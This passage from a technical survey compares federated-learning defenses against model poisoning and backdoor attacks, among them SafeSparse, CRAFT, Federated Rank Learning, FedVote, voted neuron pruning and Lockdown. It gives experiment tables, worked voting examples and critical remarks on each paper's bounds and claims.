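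In an experiment with eight attackers among 20 clients, raising γ from 0.40 to 0.45 increased the minimum group size from eight to nine, and accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10 under the Scaling attack dropped from 68.5% to 9.0%. Jin and colleagues observed that high values of γ stop the clustering from separating attackers from honest clients, and the minimum group size probably explains why.

### What SafeSparse's tests cover

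The main tests trained ResNet-20, a small image network, across 20 clients, eight of them malicious. The attackers flipped labels, sent Gaussian noise, scaled up their updates, or used IPM. Jin and colleagues tested no backdoor. The Scaling attack comes from Bagdasaryan and colleagues' work on backdoors, but Jin and colleagues used it without a trigger, only to lower accuracy.

The SafeSparse paper compares its method with nine rules: FedAvg, MultiKrum, the median, the trimmed mean, a geometric median called RFA, FedSIGN, Robust-DPFL, FLGuardian and LASA. It reports that SafeSparse stayed accurate in settings where the accuracy of many of the others collapsed, and that it recovered up to 25.7% of accuracy. The paper shows these comparisons only as graphs. The trimmed mean was unlikely to work well because it removed only 10% of the values at each end, while 40% of the clients were malicious.

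Two sets of runs on non-IID data, apparently with the same settings, give SafeSparse's own accuracy:

| Attack | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 91.6%, 91.0% | 74.7%, 71.0% | 65.3%, 65.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.5%, 91.2% | 65.4%, 70.7% | 68.8%, 67.0% |
| Scaling | 90.9%, 90.6% | 71.0%, 69.0% | 64.5%, 66.8% |
| IPM | 91.7%, 89.1% | 68.9%, 68.4% | 66.7%, 67.9% |

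In the CIFAR-100 figures, a prediction counts as correct if the true label is among the model's five best guesses, so these figures are not comparable with LASA's. On CIFAR-10, the two runs differ by up to five points, so smaller differences between settings are hard to interpret.

The tests also provide little evidence of how well SafeSparse addresses the weaknesses that motivated it. Jin and colleagues point out that sparsification often cuts uploads by more than 99%, but their clients sent between 40% and 60% of the packs. When clients send 50%, two random masks have an expected overlap of about one third. With β at 0.6, the server can drop a client only if its score is below 43% of the highest, so it would drop a client with a random mask only if the highest score were above about 0.78. None of the four attacks involved deliberately choosing packs that few honest clients send.

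Their convergence theorem suggests that stronger sparsification would be harder to handle. If clients keep a share α of their parameters, one part of the remaining error is proportional to (1 − α)/α². This factor is 2 when clients keep half and 9,900 when they keep 1%. The theorem covers only strongly convex losses, which neural networks don't have, and assumes that the filtering errors are bounded.

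### A sparse attack on full updates

Attackers can use sparsity even when clients send full updates. *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that combines strong changes to a small set of sensitive parameters with faint changes elsewhere. Rules that measure the distance between whole updates can miss the strong changes, and rules that check each coordinate can miss the faint ones. The attackers know the network and can see or predict honest updates, but they don't know which defense the server uses.

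A ResNet-20 model trained on CIFAR-10 with five malicious clients out of 25 reached these final accuracies. The hybrid attack here is the version with a fixed strength and a limit on changes to the last layer. GAS splits each update into parts and checks them separately.

| Defense | IID, no attack | IID, ALIE | IID, hybrid attack | Non-IID, no attack | Non-IID, hybrid attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
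| MultiKrum | 89.2% | 55.8% | 16.3% | 88.1% | 9.8% |
| Bulyan | 87.6% | 47.1% | 31.3% | 86.0% | 9.9% |
| Median | 88.0% | 45.1% | 35.7% | 79.9% | 22.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 87.8% | 72.8% | 39.5% | 86.7% | 10.0% |
| GAS with Bulyan | 87.6% | 81.1% | 52.5% | 86.3% | 9.2% |

Random guessing would get 10% right. Checking an update in parts helped only when the data were IID. LASA may have the same weakness, although its tests differ from GAS's and the main comparison did not include LASA. The attack is untargeted, so the results don't measure resistance to backdoors, but they show that changes to a few important parameters can get past rules that stop cruder attacks. Top-k sparsification might not help, because it keeps only the largest changes.

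### Detecting attacks by how updates compress

CRAFT, the defense Shome and Eiers (2026) present in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, uses compression to detect attackers. Its compressor stores approximate values but keeps the error within a set limit. Honest and malicious updates may lose different details when compressed, even if they look alike beforehand.

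The server decompresses each update it receives. In every coordinate, it subtracts the clients' median and divides by their typical distance from that median. It then compresses the result again and records five measurements, which Shome and Eiers call a footprint:

- the error relative to the update's length
- the change in direction
- the mean squared error
- the change in the share of values near zero
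- the compression ratio

They found that top-k sparsification leaves a much less informative footprint. It keeps some values exactly and deletes the others, so the relative error r and the cosine similarity c always satisfy r² + c² = 1, and each can be calculated from the other.

CRAFT looks for the client whose footprint has a majority of clients closest around it. If d is another client's distance from this center, divided by the radius that contains the majority, its trust is

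a = 1 / (1 + (2d)⁴)

A client at the center has a trust of 1, one halfway to the edge has 0.5, and one at the edge has about 0.06. The server then takes a coordinate-wise median of the updates, weighted by trust. An honest client with an unusual footprint therefore has little influence, even though CRAFT never formally rejects any client.

Shome and Eiers tested CRAFT with IID data, nine malicious clients out of 25 and six untargeted attacks on each of three datasets. CRAFT had the highest accuracy in seven of the 18 cases and was within 1.7 points of the best rule in the others. DnC, which looks for suspicious directions in the updates, came first in eight cases. However, unlike CRAFT, DnC requires the number of attackers as an input.

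Non-IID data weakened the signal. Under MinMax on CIFAR-10, lowering the Dirichlet parameter from 1.0 to 0.3 raised the attackers' share of the total weight from 0.28% to 1.21%, still far below the 36% they would have in a plain average. Shome and Eiers also tried an adaptive version of IPM that chose its strength after simulating CRAFT but could not change its direction or footprint. It did little extra damage on CIFAR-10 and more on Fashion-MNIST.

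Shome and Eiers exclude backdoors from their threat model. CRAFT might still help against them, because dividing by the clients' typical distance from the median makes even a small change stand out where most clients leave a coordinate unchanged. The same step would make the bird photographer's update look suspicious. Shome and Eiers argue that attacks too weak to alter the footprint are less likely to do much harm, but a backdoor can succeed without lowering the model's accuracy.

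## Federated Rank Learning and votes on network connections

LASA, SafeSparse and CRAFT inspect updates made of ordinary numbers, so an attacker can search for harmful values that pass the inspection. *Every Vote Counts* (Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2023) proposed Federated Rank Learning (FRL) to remove most of the attacker's freedom to choose values. Instead of sending parameter values, each client ranks the network's connections by importance, and the server adds up the rankings to decide which connections stay.

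### Training without changing the weights

Federated Rank Learning (FRL) gives every connection in a neural network a random weight at the start and never changes it. Training instead searches for a subset of the connections, or subnetwork, that works well with those weights. This relies on the conjecture that a large network with random weights contains subnetworks that perform about as well as a fully trained network.

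The server sends every client the same random seed, from which the client generates the weights and a starting score for each connection. The client arranges the scores to match the current global ranking, then trains on its own data with only the top-scoring half of each layer switched on. After each small batch, it adjusts the scores. For a connection with weight W from unit u to unit v, the rule is

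s ← s − η · (∂L/∂I) · Z · W

Here Z is the output of unit u, I is the total input to unit v, L is the loss and η is the learning rate. The score rises if a stronger signal from u to v would reduce the loss. The client then sorts the scores and sends only their order. In Lockdown, by contrast, clients choose masks while training the weights as usual.

Because clients send only the order of their scores, an attacker gains nothing by inflating them. Mozaffari and colleagues tested this by having the server average the scores instead of adding up rankings. On CIFAR-10, that version reached 84.2% accuracy without an attack but only 10.0%, the same as random guessing, when 10% of clients were malicious. The protection therefore comes from the rankings rather than the fixed weights.

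### A vote with three clients

Suppose a layer has six connections, A to F, and the server keeps three. Each client gives 0 points to the connection it considers least important and 5 to the most important. The table shows an honest vote, then two dishonest rankings that the third client could send instead.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Server keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
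| Client 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | |
| Client 3, honest | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | |
| Total | 14 | 10 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 1 | A, B, C |
| Client 3, honest ranking reversed | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 6 | A, B, C |
| Client 3, raising D and lowering B | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 11 | 9 | 3 | 2 | A, C, D |

If the third client reverses the whole ranking, the result doesn't change, but if it sends a ranking aimed at the closest contest, D replaces B. It can't get E selected, because E has 1 point from the other two clients and could reach at most 6, while A, B and C already have at least 7.

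Unlike a FedAvg update, a ranking also works like a fixed budget, since it has only one top place and one bottom place.

The server holds a separate vote in each layer and needs only the totals. Like RLR, FRL could therefore work with secure aggregation if something stops clients from sending invalid votes.

### A bound that assumes no coordination

Mozaffari and colleagues derived an upper limit on the probability that the vote drops a useful connection. With n clients, a malicious share α, and a probability p that an honest client includes the connection in its own subnetwork, the limit is

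½ · √(np(1 − p)) / [n · (p + α(1 − 2p) − ½)]

The term p + α(1 − 2p) − ½ equals (p − ½)(1 − 2α). Attackers therefore weaken the bound by a factor of 1/(1 − 2α), as in Bernstein and colleagues' result for sign votes. The bound applies only if p is more than one half and attackers are a minority.

With 25 clients and p = 0.8, the limit is 13% without attackers and 22% with five attackers. If honest clients agree less and p falls to 0.6, the limit rises to 49% without attackers and 82% with five. As with votes on signs, the protection depends heavily on how much honest clients agree.

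*FRL*, an earlier version of the paper (Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021), gives the full proof. To simplify the problem, the proof assumes that malicious clients don't collude and that each votes against whatever its own data suggests, so it sometimes supports a useful connection by mistake. Attackers who coordinate can exceed the bound. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and p = 0.6, the bound on the probability that the server drops a useful connection is 41%. If all 20 attackers vote against the connection, it needs more than 50 votes from the 80 honest clients but can expect only 48, and the server drops it about 71% of the time.

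The proof also replaces the rankings with a yes-or-no vote on whether each connection belongs in the subnetwork. Mozaffari and colleagues argue that the bound carries over to the real vote because rankings are more nuanced. This is doubtful, because a ranking lets one client express a much stronger preference than another. Suppose a layer has 1,000 connections and the cutoff is near an average rank of 500. Ten honest clients who each rank a connection at 550 together put it 500 points above the cutoff. A single attacker who gives it the lowest rank cancels all ten, but would lose ten to one in a yes-or-no vote.

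### Results against reversed rankings

Mozaffari and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 1,000 clients, using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 1. FEMNIST, which is naturally non-IID, had 3,400 clients, one for each writer. The server picked 25 clients per round for 2,000 rounds. The malicious clients reversed their rankings against FRL, reversed their signs against signSGD, and used an attack optimized for each rule against the trimmed mean and MultiKrum. Those two rules had an advantage because they were given the exact share of attackers, which FRL doesn't need.

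The table gives the final accuracy in percent, averaged over all clients' test data.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, 10% malicious | CIFAR-10, 20% malicious | FEMNIST, no attack | FEMNIST, 10% malicious | FEMNIST, 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 85.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 85.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 84.9 | 56.3 | 20.5 | 85.2 | 72.7 | 56.2 |
| MultiKrum | 84.7 | 58.8 | 25.6 | 85.2 | 80.9 | 23.7 |
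| signSGD | 79.1 | 39.7 | 10.0 | 79.3 | 76.7 | 55.1 |
| FRL | 85.3 | 79.0 | 69.5 | 84.2 | 83.0 | 65.8 |
| Sparse FRL, top half | 77.6 | 41.7 | 39.7 | 75.2 | 70.5 | 60.4 |

FRL was the most accurate rule under every attack in the table. It also reduced accuracy very little when nobody attacked, unlike RLR, SparseFed and FedSECA. Even when each client had images from only two CIFAR-10 classes, FRL reached 70.9% accuracy and FedAvg 70.6%. On Tiny-ImageNet with ResNet-18, FRL reached 31.0% and FedAvg 30.8%.

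The advantage doesn't seem to depend on carefully chosen settings. In the 2021 version, Mozaffari and colleagues varied the batch size, the amount of local training and the learning rate, with 10% of clients malicious. FRL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 73.5% and 83.1%, while MultiKrum's ranged from 10.0% to 58.8%.

An FRL upload on CIFAR-10 is 13.1 MB, compared with 20.1 MB for FedAvg. Sparse FRL reduces this further by having each client send only the top part of its ranking, and the server counts the missing connections as zero. Sending partial rankings made the vote much easier to attack, which Mozaffari and colleagues attribute to the missing half of the rankings. They also write that sparse FRL performs very close to full FRL even when clients send only the top tenth, but this contradicts their own results, which show 27.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that setting.

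### Connections near the cutoff

In the three-client example, the reversed ranking failed because it wasted its extreme places on connections that weren't close to the cutoff. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Edges are Equally Robust*, studied the connections that are close to it. They proved that attackers can move a connection across the cutoff in one round only if its total from the honest clients, w, satisfies

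w_max − m(n − 1) < w < w_min + m(n − 1)

Here n is the number of connections in the layer and m is the number of malicious clients in the round. w_min is the lowest honest total among the connections the server would keep without the attackers, and w_max is the highest honest total among the rest. The term m(n − 1) is the most the attackers can change the gap between two connections, because each attacker can change it by at most n − 1 points, by ranking one first and the other last.

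The range is a little too wide. In the six-connection example, it includes every connection, even though E and F were out of reach. To drop a connection, attackers have to lift a rejected one above it, but the formula compares that connection with the weakest one the server keeps. In a layer with many thousands of connections, w_min and w_max are almost equal, so the error hardly matters. A connection inside the range may still be hard to move, because attackers can put only a few connections at the extremes of their rankings.

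Suppose a layer has 1,000 connections, the server keeps half, and five of 25 clients are malicious. Together, the attackers can shift a connection's total score by up to 5 × 999 = 4,995 points, equivalent to about 250 places in each of the 20 honest clients' rankings. A connection is therefore safe only if honest clients rank it, on average, roughly in the top or bottom quarter of the layer. One attacker among 25 clients can overcome an average margin of about 42 places. Gong and colleagues found that about 10% of connections were vulnerable to a single attacker on CIFAR-10 and 11% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. When 40% of clients were malicious, every connection was vulnerable.

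The Vulnerable Edge Manipulation (VEM) attack concentrates on these connections. It assumes that the malicious clients have some clean data and know how FRL works but can't see honest clients' rankings. The malicious clients estimate which connections are vulnerable from their own data or from the previous global ranking. In non-IID tests, estimates from the previous ranking identified more than 95% of the vulnerable connections.

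Gong and colleagues report damage as the share of the model's accuracy lost to an attack. The next table converts this to the remaining accuracy. One in five clients was malicious, and the data were IID.

| Dataset | FRL, no attack | FRL, reversed rankings | FRL, VEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6% | 98.0% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 73.0% | 24.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1% | 73.3% | 39.9% |
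| EMNIST, handwritten characters | 78.1% | 66.6% | 34.4% |

VEM did far more damage to FRL than reversed rankings, which Mozaffari and colleagues had called the worst case. On CIFAR-10, adding random noise to the attackers' scores was also far more damaging, cutting the model's accuracy by 47%, compared with 14% for reversed rankings. The earlier results therefore show how FRL handles a fairly weak attack.

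Fewer attackers could still cause most of this damage. With 10% of clients malicious, VEM reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30%, a relative loss of 64.5%. In tests on MNIST, making the clients' data more uneven strengthened the attack. The theorem would predict this if disagreement among honest clients brings more totals close to the cutoff.

VEM does more damage by combining its two parts, targeting vulnerable connections and optimizing the attackers' rankings, than by using either alone. On MNIST, reversing only the vulnerable connections reduced accuracy by about 25%, and optimizing the rankings over all connections reduced it by about 24%. Optimizing the rankings over the vulnerable connections reduced it by 56%.

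### Defenses added to FRL

Gong and colleagues also combined FRL with other defenses. They considered the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan unsuitable for rankings because these rules treat each coordinate separately. MultiKrum and DnC could filter whole rankings. FLTrust gives more weight to clients that resemble a reference the server computes from clean data. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients that resemble each other. A defense named after Fang tests contributions on clean data that the server holds.

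| Defense added to FRL | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, VEM | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, VEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 24.2% | 98.6% | 43.6% |
| MultiKrum | 75.0% | 23.7% | 95.4% | 49.5% |
| DnC | 81.0% | 28.4% | 99.0% | 48.5% |
| FLTrust | 75.4% | 26.5% | 94.5% | 46.0% |
| FoolsGold | 74.9% | 21.8% | 93.7% | 46.2% |
| Fang's clean-data test | 84.5% | 25.0% | 96.9% | 57.4% |

None of the defenses came close to restoring the model, and several lowered its accuracy by about ten points on CIFAR-10 even without an attack. The differences between the defenses are uncertain because the study reports the damage under Fang's test on MNIST as both 40.7% and 47.7%, apparently for the same settings.

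Gong and colleagues then designed a defense specifically for FRL. It measures how much each client's chosen subnetwork overlaps with the others', sorts the clients into two groups by average overlap, and drops the group with less. SafeSparse's mask check uses a similar idea. The FRL defense left 26.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under VEM, and it lowered accuracy without an attack from 85.3% to 75.6%. It also wrongly dropped around 20% of honest clients. Honest clients also disagree about connections near the cutoff, so an attacker who changes those connections hardly stands out.

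FLCert, a defense that uses separate groups of clients and has a mathematical guarantee, did even worse. When 20% of clients were malicious, the VEM attack cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 86.5%.

### What this means for backdoors

The 2021 version of FRL covers only untargeted poisoning. The 2023 version adds backdoor tests, but Mozaffari and colleagues still focus on untargeted attacks, which they consider more severe because such attacks affect most clients. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 2% of clients malicious, the semantic backdoors of Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached an average ASR of 82.7% against FedAvg and 49.2% against FRL. Clean accuracy was about 84% with both.

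FRL weakened the backdoor considerably but didn't stop it, even though attackers were rare. If the server picked 25 clients at random each round, as in the main experiments, about 60% of rounds had no attacker. The comparison is with undefended FedAvg, so these figures don't show whether FRL resists backdoors better than a rule such as MultiKrum.

Gong and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks and suggested targeted ones as future work, but their findings still give reason to worry about backdoors. Honest clients either disagree about the connections near the cutoff or don't consider them especially important, so an attacker might be able to swap some of them with little effect on clean accuracy, just as F3BA alters parameters that matter little to the main task. VEM ruined the MNIST model by replacing about 30% of the connections in its subnetwork. A backdoor might require replacing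 far fewer, so attackers could concentrate their whole attack budget on those.

FRL makes a backdoor harder to build in other ways. An attacker can't set any weight, so it has to build the backdoor from the network's existing random weights. Each connection it adds displaces another, which may harm the model and lead honest clients to reverse the change in the next round. But if the swap makes little difference to honest clients, they have little reason to vote out the attacker's connections.

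Neither study shows how these effects balance. The backdoor attacks that Mozaffari and colleagues name are older than FRL, so they weren't designed for its vote, and VEM has no trigger. An attacker who combined a trigger with an attack designed for the vote might exceed an ASR of 49.2% with the same number of clients.

### FedVote and voting weight by reputation

FRL counts every client's ranking equally, even if that client has often disagreed with the others. FedVote, introduced in *Federated Learning via Plurality Vote* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2021), lets clients vote on the weights themselves and gives more influence to clients that usually agree with the result. Almost every weight in the final network is either −1 or +1.

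During local training, each client keeps a value between −1 and 1 for every weight. Before sending the values, the client randomly rounds each one to a vote of +1 or −1, so that a value of 0.6 becomes +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 otherwise. The server counts the votes for each weight and sends back the share that were +1. Clients use these shares to calculate their starting values for the next round.

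Random rounding preserves the average, so the basic version of FedVote gives the same result as FedAvg in expectation. Its accuracy fell rapidly as more attackers joined. The robust version, Byzantine-FedVote, calculates the share of model weights on which each client's vote matched the outcome. The server averages this share over past rounds, counting recent rounds more, and sets the client's voting weight in proportion to that average.

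If 16 honest clients match the result on 80% of the weights and 15 attackers match it on 20%, the attackers' share of the vote falls from 48% to 19%. Attackers who vote at random instead match about half of the results and keep 37% of the vote. The scheme assumes that at least half of the clients are honest, since otherwise the attackers could decide the results and earn the better reputation.

Yue and colleagues tested these numbers of clients on CIFAR-10, dividing the data among clients with a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5. The attackers reversed their votes, trained on wrong labels or voted at random. Byzantine-FedVote lost less than 7% of accuracy under each attack, even with 15 attackers, and did better than the median, Krum and signSGD. However, coarser weights reduced accuracy even without attackers. FedVote reached 74.6% on non-IID CIFAR-10 with two possible values per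 weight, and 77.6% when the weights could also be zero.

Yue and colleagues didn't test backdoors, and weighting votes by reputation would probably do little to stop one. A malicious client that changes only 1% of its votes would keep almost all of its voting weight, as it would with FedSECA's concordance ratio.

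## Lockdown and votes on which parameters survive

Federated Rank Learning and FedVote build the model from clients' votes. Two other defenses train the weights in the usual way and let clients vote on which parts of the finished model to keep. In the earlier one, *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* by Wu, Yang and colleagues, clients vote on neurons. In Lockdown, which followed in 2023, clients vote on individual parameters, and each client is allowed to train only some of them.

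### Voting on which neurons to remove

Earlier research on models trained in one place found that backdoors often rely on neurons that respond to the trigger but are barely active on ordinary images. A defender with clean images can run them through the model and prune, or remove, the least active neurons. A federated server usually has no representative clean images, so Wu and colleagues had the clients measure neuron activity instead.

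After training, each client runs its own data through the model and records the average activity of every neuron in the last convolutional layer, the last of the layers that scan an image for patterns. The clients can then vote in two ways:

- In the ranking vote, each client ranks the neurons by activity, and the server averages the ranks.
- In the majority vote, the server announces a pruning rate, such as 50%. Each client marks that share of the neurons, the least active ones, with 0 and the rest with 1. The server adds up the marks.

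Either way, the server removes neurons in order, starting with those the clients consider least active, and stops when accuracy on a small validation set falls too far. A server without a validation set can have the clients report accuracy, although malicious clients could lie about that too.

After pruning, the clients can fine-tune the model for about ten more rounds to recover lost accuracy. The server then corrects extreme weights. It does this after any fine-tuning because malicious clients take part in that too. The server calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the weights in the same layer and sets to zero every weight outside μ ± Δσ, where Δ is a number it chooses. Wu and colleagues reasoned that if more neurons support the correct label than the attacker's label, the attacker needs unusually large weights or inputs to reverse the prediction.

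Pruning alone was unreliable, and its success depended on the labels the attacker chose. Wu and colleagues tried 18 combinations of a digit to attack and a label to replace it with on MNIST, using ten clients that each held three digits and one attacker that scaled up its updates. The ranking vote brought the ASR below 10% in five cases and the majority vote in seven. In all the other cases, the ASR stayed above 97%. Wu and colleagues explain that some neurons serve both the backdoor and the ordinary task, so the server stops pruning before it reaches them.

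Correcting extreme weights alone was also not enough. It cut the average ASR from over 99% to 3.2% in a very small network but had no effect in a larger one. A larger network has many spare neurons, and a backdoor spread over enough of them may not need extreme weights.

The two steps worked better together. The next table gives averages over nine target labels. One client in ten was malicious on Fashion-MNIST, while on CIFAR-10 four in ten were, and they used DBA. The averages after pruning are calculated from the individual results.

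| Stage | ASR, Fashion-MNIST | Clean accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 99.7% | 88.1% | 87.6% | 72.4% |
| After pruning | 23.6% | 82.8% | 46.6% | 71.9% |
| After correcting extreme weights | 1.9% | 82.5% | 13.0% | 71.0% |
| With fine-tuning before the correction | 6.4% | 86.4% | 32.7% | 71.5% |

Fine-tuning was worthwhile on Fashion-MNIST, where it recovered almost four points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it recovered half a point and raised the attack success rate to almost a third, probably because four of the ten clients doing the fine-tuning were attackers.

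The final ASR also depended on the shape of the trigger. In a test of five triggers on MNIST with Δ fixed at 3, it was below 2% for three triggers but about 33% and 35% for the other two. Wu and colleagues note that a better choice of Δ would have lowered those figures.

Wu and colleagues also considered attackers who know the method and could lie in the vote, build the backdoor from neurons that honest clients need, or remove extreme weights from their own updates. They report that none of these tactics helped much, but give no figures, and they attribute the result partly to attackers making up only 10% of the clients.

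### Voted pruning against F3BA

Fang and Chen tested the ranking vote under the name FedMV Pruning, with their usual 20 clients and four attackers. F3BA, DBA and Neurotoxin succeeded against it on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, only F3BA succeeded; the ASR of the other two soon fell as training continued. They report these ASRs only in graphs.

Pruning also lowered clean accuracy when nobody attacked, from FedAvg's 71.70% to 63.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.80% to 32.06% on Tiny-ImageNet. With attackers present, accuracy dropped suddenly in some rounds. Fang and Chen blame the correction of extreme weights, which sometimes erased large weights that were important for the main task. They conclude that the method can't pick out the parameters a backdoor depends on.

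In Fang and Chen's version, the server erased extreme weights every few rounds during training. Wu and colleagues erased them only once, at the end of training, and checked accuracy on a validation set as they did so, which should limit the loss of accuracy. Fang and Chen's test may therefore overstate how much accuracy the original method loses, but it is harder to explain the success of all three attacks on CIFAR-10 by this difference in procedure.

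LPSF, another pruning defense, removes weakly active connections and had similar trouble in *FL-PBM* (2026). Early in training on IID data from a German traffic sign dataset, the attack success rate was still about 70% and clean accuracy was below 50%.

### Why pruning works less well after federated training

*Lockdown* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared two backdoored models to find out why pruning struggles in federated learning. Both were ResNet-9 networks trained on CIFAR-10 under the BadNets attack, one with all the data in one place and the other with FedAvg.

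They applied an existing method, CLP, to both the federated model and the centrally trained one. CLP needs no data. It calculates how strongly each channel (a filter and its output) can react to a change in its input, and prunes the channels with unusually high values. On the federated model, CLP brought the ASR down to about 30% only after pruning so many channels that clean accuracy fell by about 35 points. The channels' values were much closer together than in the centrally trained model, so the malicious channels were hard to tell apart from the rest. The same was true of the total size of each channel's weights.

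Huang and colleagues call this the poison-coupling effect. It seems to conflict with the earlier tests, where correcting extreme weights worked because malicious weights stood out. The results probably differ because Wu and colleagues' attacker scaled up its updates, while BadNets only alters the training data. The comparison covers one network, one attack and one model of each kind, so it doesn't show that every federated backdoor blends in this well.

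Huang and colleagues concluded that a defense should keep malicious and ordinary parameters apart during training, since finding them afterwards is so hard.

### How Lockdown trains and votes

In Lockdown, each client i has a mask mᵢ that marks the parameters it may train. All clients generate the same starting mask from a shared random seed. In the main tests, each mask kept a quarter of the network's parameters, with a smaller share kept in larger layers. When Huang and colleagues kept the same share in every layer, clean accuracy on IID CIFAR-10 data fell from 90.1% to 81.7%.

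At the start of each round, the server sends client i only the parameters in its mask, mᵢ ⊙ w, where w is the shared model and ⊙ multiplies two lists position by position. The client then goes through three steps:

- **Recovery.** The client calculates the gradient on its own data, including for parameters outside its mask. It adds the outside parameters with the largest gradients to the mask, because changing them would do most to reduce its loss. Clients skip this step in the first round.
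- **Training.** The client trains as usual but changes only the parameters in its mask. If v is the client's copy of the model, η the learning rate and fᵢ its loss, each training step is

v ← v − η · mᵢ ⊙ ∇fᵢ(v)

- **Pruning.** The client removes the parameters with the smallest absolute values from its mask.

In round t, pruning removes a share αₜ of each layer's parameters, and the next round's recovery adds the same number back. The share shrinks from α₀ to almost zero over the T rounds of training:

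αₜ = ½ · α₀ · (1 + cos(πt / T))

The client sends its trained parameters and its new mask to the server. With M clients, and Δᵢ as client i's update, the server calculates the next model as

w′ = w + (1/M) · Σᵢ mᵢ ⊙ Δᵢ

The server divides by the total number of clients, M, so a parameter that only one client trains moves slowly. Huang and colleagues' formula uses the mask from after pruning, while their pseudocode uses the mask from before recovery. These masks differ only in the few parameters that a client swaps in one round.

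After the last round, the server counts how many masks contain each parameter and sets those below a threshold θ to zero:

w̃[j] = w[j] if Σᵢ mᵢ[j] ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

Huang and colleagues call this final vote consensus fusion. They expected parameters that respond to a trigger to be useless to honest clients and therefore absent from most masks. In their tests, the vote lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 80 percentage points and raised clean accuracy by up to 60. The accuracy gain probably comes from removing parameters that no client trained, which keep their random starting values in the server's copy of the model until the vote.

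Training with masks also saves bandwidth. With 40 clients, traffic in both directions falls from 2.10 GB per round to 0.525 GB. The lower figure appears to count only parameter values, and a mask with one bit per parameter would add about an eighth to each upload. The smaller model does not necessarily run faster, because current hardware speeds up sparse networks only when the zeros follow a regular pattern.

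The aggregation and the vote are both sums, which secure aggregation could compute. But the server also uses each client's mask to decide which parameters to send that client, so Lockdown as designed requires clients to reveal their masks.

### Five clients and eight parameters

Suppose a network has eight parameters, each mask holds four, and the shared starting mask contains parameters 1 to 4. After the first round of training, client 1's values for these four are 0.8, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.05. It prunes parameter 4, which has the smallest magnitude. In the next round, its gradients for parameters 4 to 8 have magnitudes of 0.03, 0.4, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.05, so it adds parameter 5, which has the largest.

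Suppose the threshold is 3 and every client makes one such swap during training. Client 4 is the bird photographer from the earlier examples, and client 5 is an attacker whose triggered images produce a large gradient at parameter 8.

| Parameter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Client 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
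| Client 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Client 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Client 4, bird photographer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Client 5, attacker | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of masks | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After the vote | kept | kept | kept | zero | kept | zero | zero | zero |

The vote removes parameter 8, which stores part of the backdoor, and parameter 6, which stores some of what the model learned about the bird. Like the median and RLR, Lockdown discards knowledge that only one client has.

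The vote depends only on which parameters are in each client's mask, not on how the client changed them. The attacker also trained parameters 1, 2 and 3, and those survive with whatever changes it made. Lockdown can therefore remove a backdoor only if the attacker has stored an essential part of it in parameters that most honest clients don't hold.

### Tests with 40 clients

Huang and colleagues' main tests ran for 200 rounds on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-9 and 40 clients, four of them malicious. The malicious clients used BadNets to poison half of their images. The threshold was 20, so a parameter survived if at least half of the masks contained it. The non-IID tests used a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5. In the table, RFA is the geometric median.

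| Rule | ASR, IID | Clean accuracy, IID | ASR, non-IID | Clean accuracy, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 66.1% | 91.0% | 86.4% | 88.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 61.7% | 90.9% | 84.6% | 88.3% |
| RFA | 83.7% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| RLR | 4.3% | 86.3% | 29.5% | 72.9% |
| Krum | 4.3% | 76.4% | 11.1% | 43.4% |
| Lockdown | 7.1% | 90.1% | 3.4% | 86.1% |

With IID data, RLR and Krum stopped the backdoor at least as well as Lockdown, but both lost more accuracy. With non-IID data, Lockdown had the lowest ASR and was within three points of FedAvg's accuracy, while RLR lost about 16 points and Krum about 45.

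A low ASR doesn't mean that the model classifies triggered images correctly, because it could be giving them a different wrong label. Huang and colleagues therefore also measured how often the model gave these images their true label. In the non-IID test, this rose from 13.0% with FedAvg to 82.2% with Lockdown, so the model trained with Lockdown mostly ignored the trigger.

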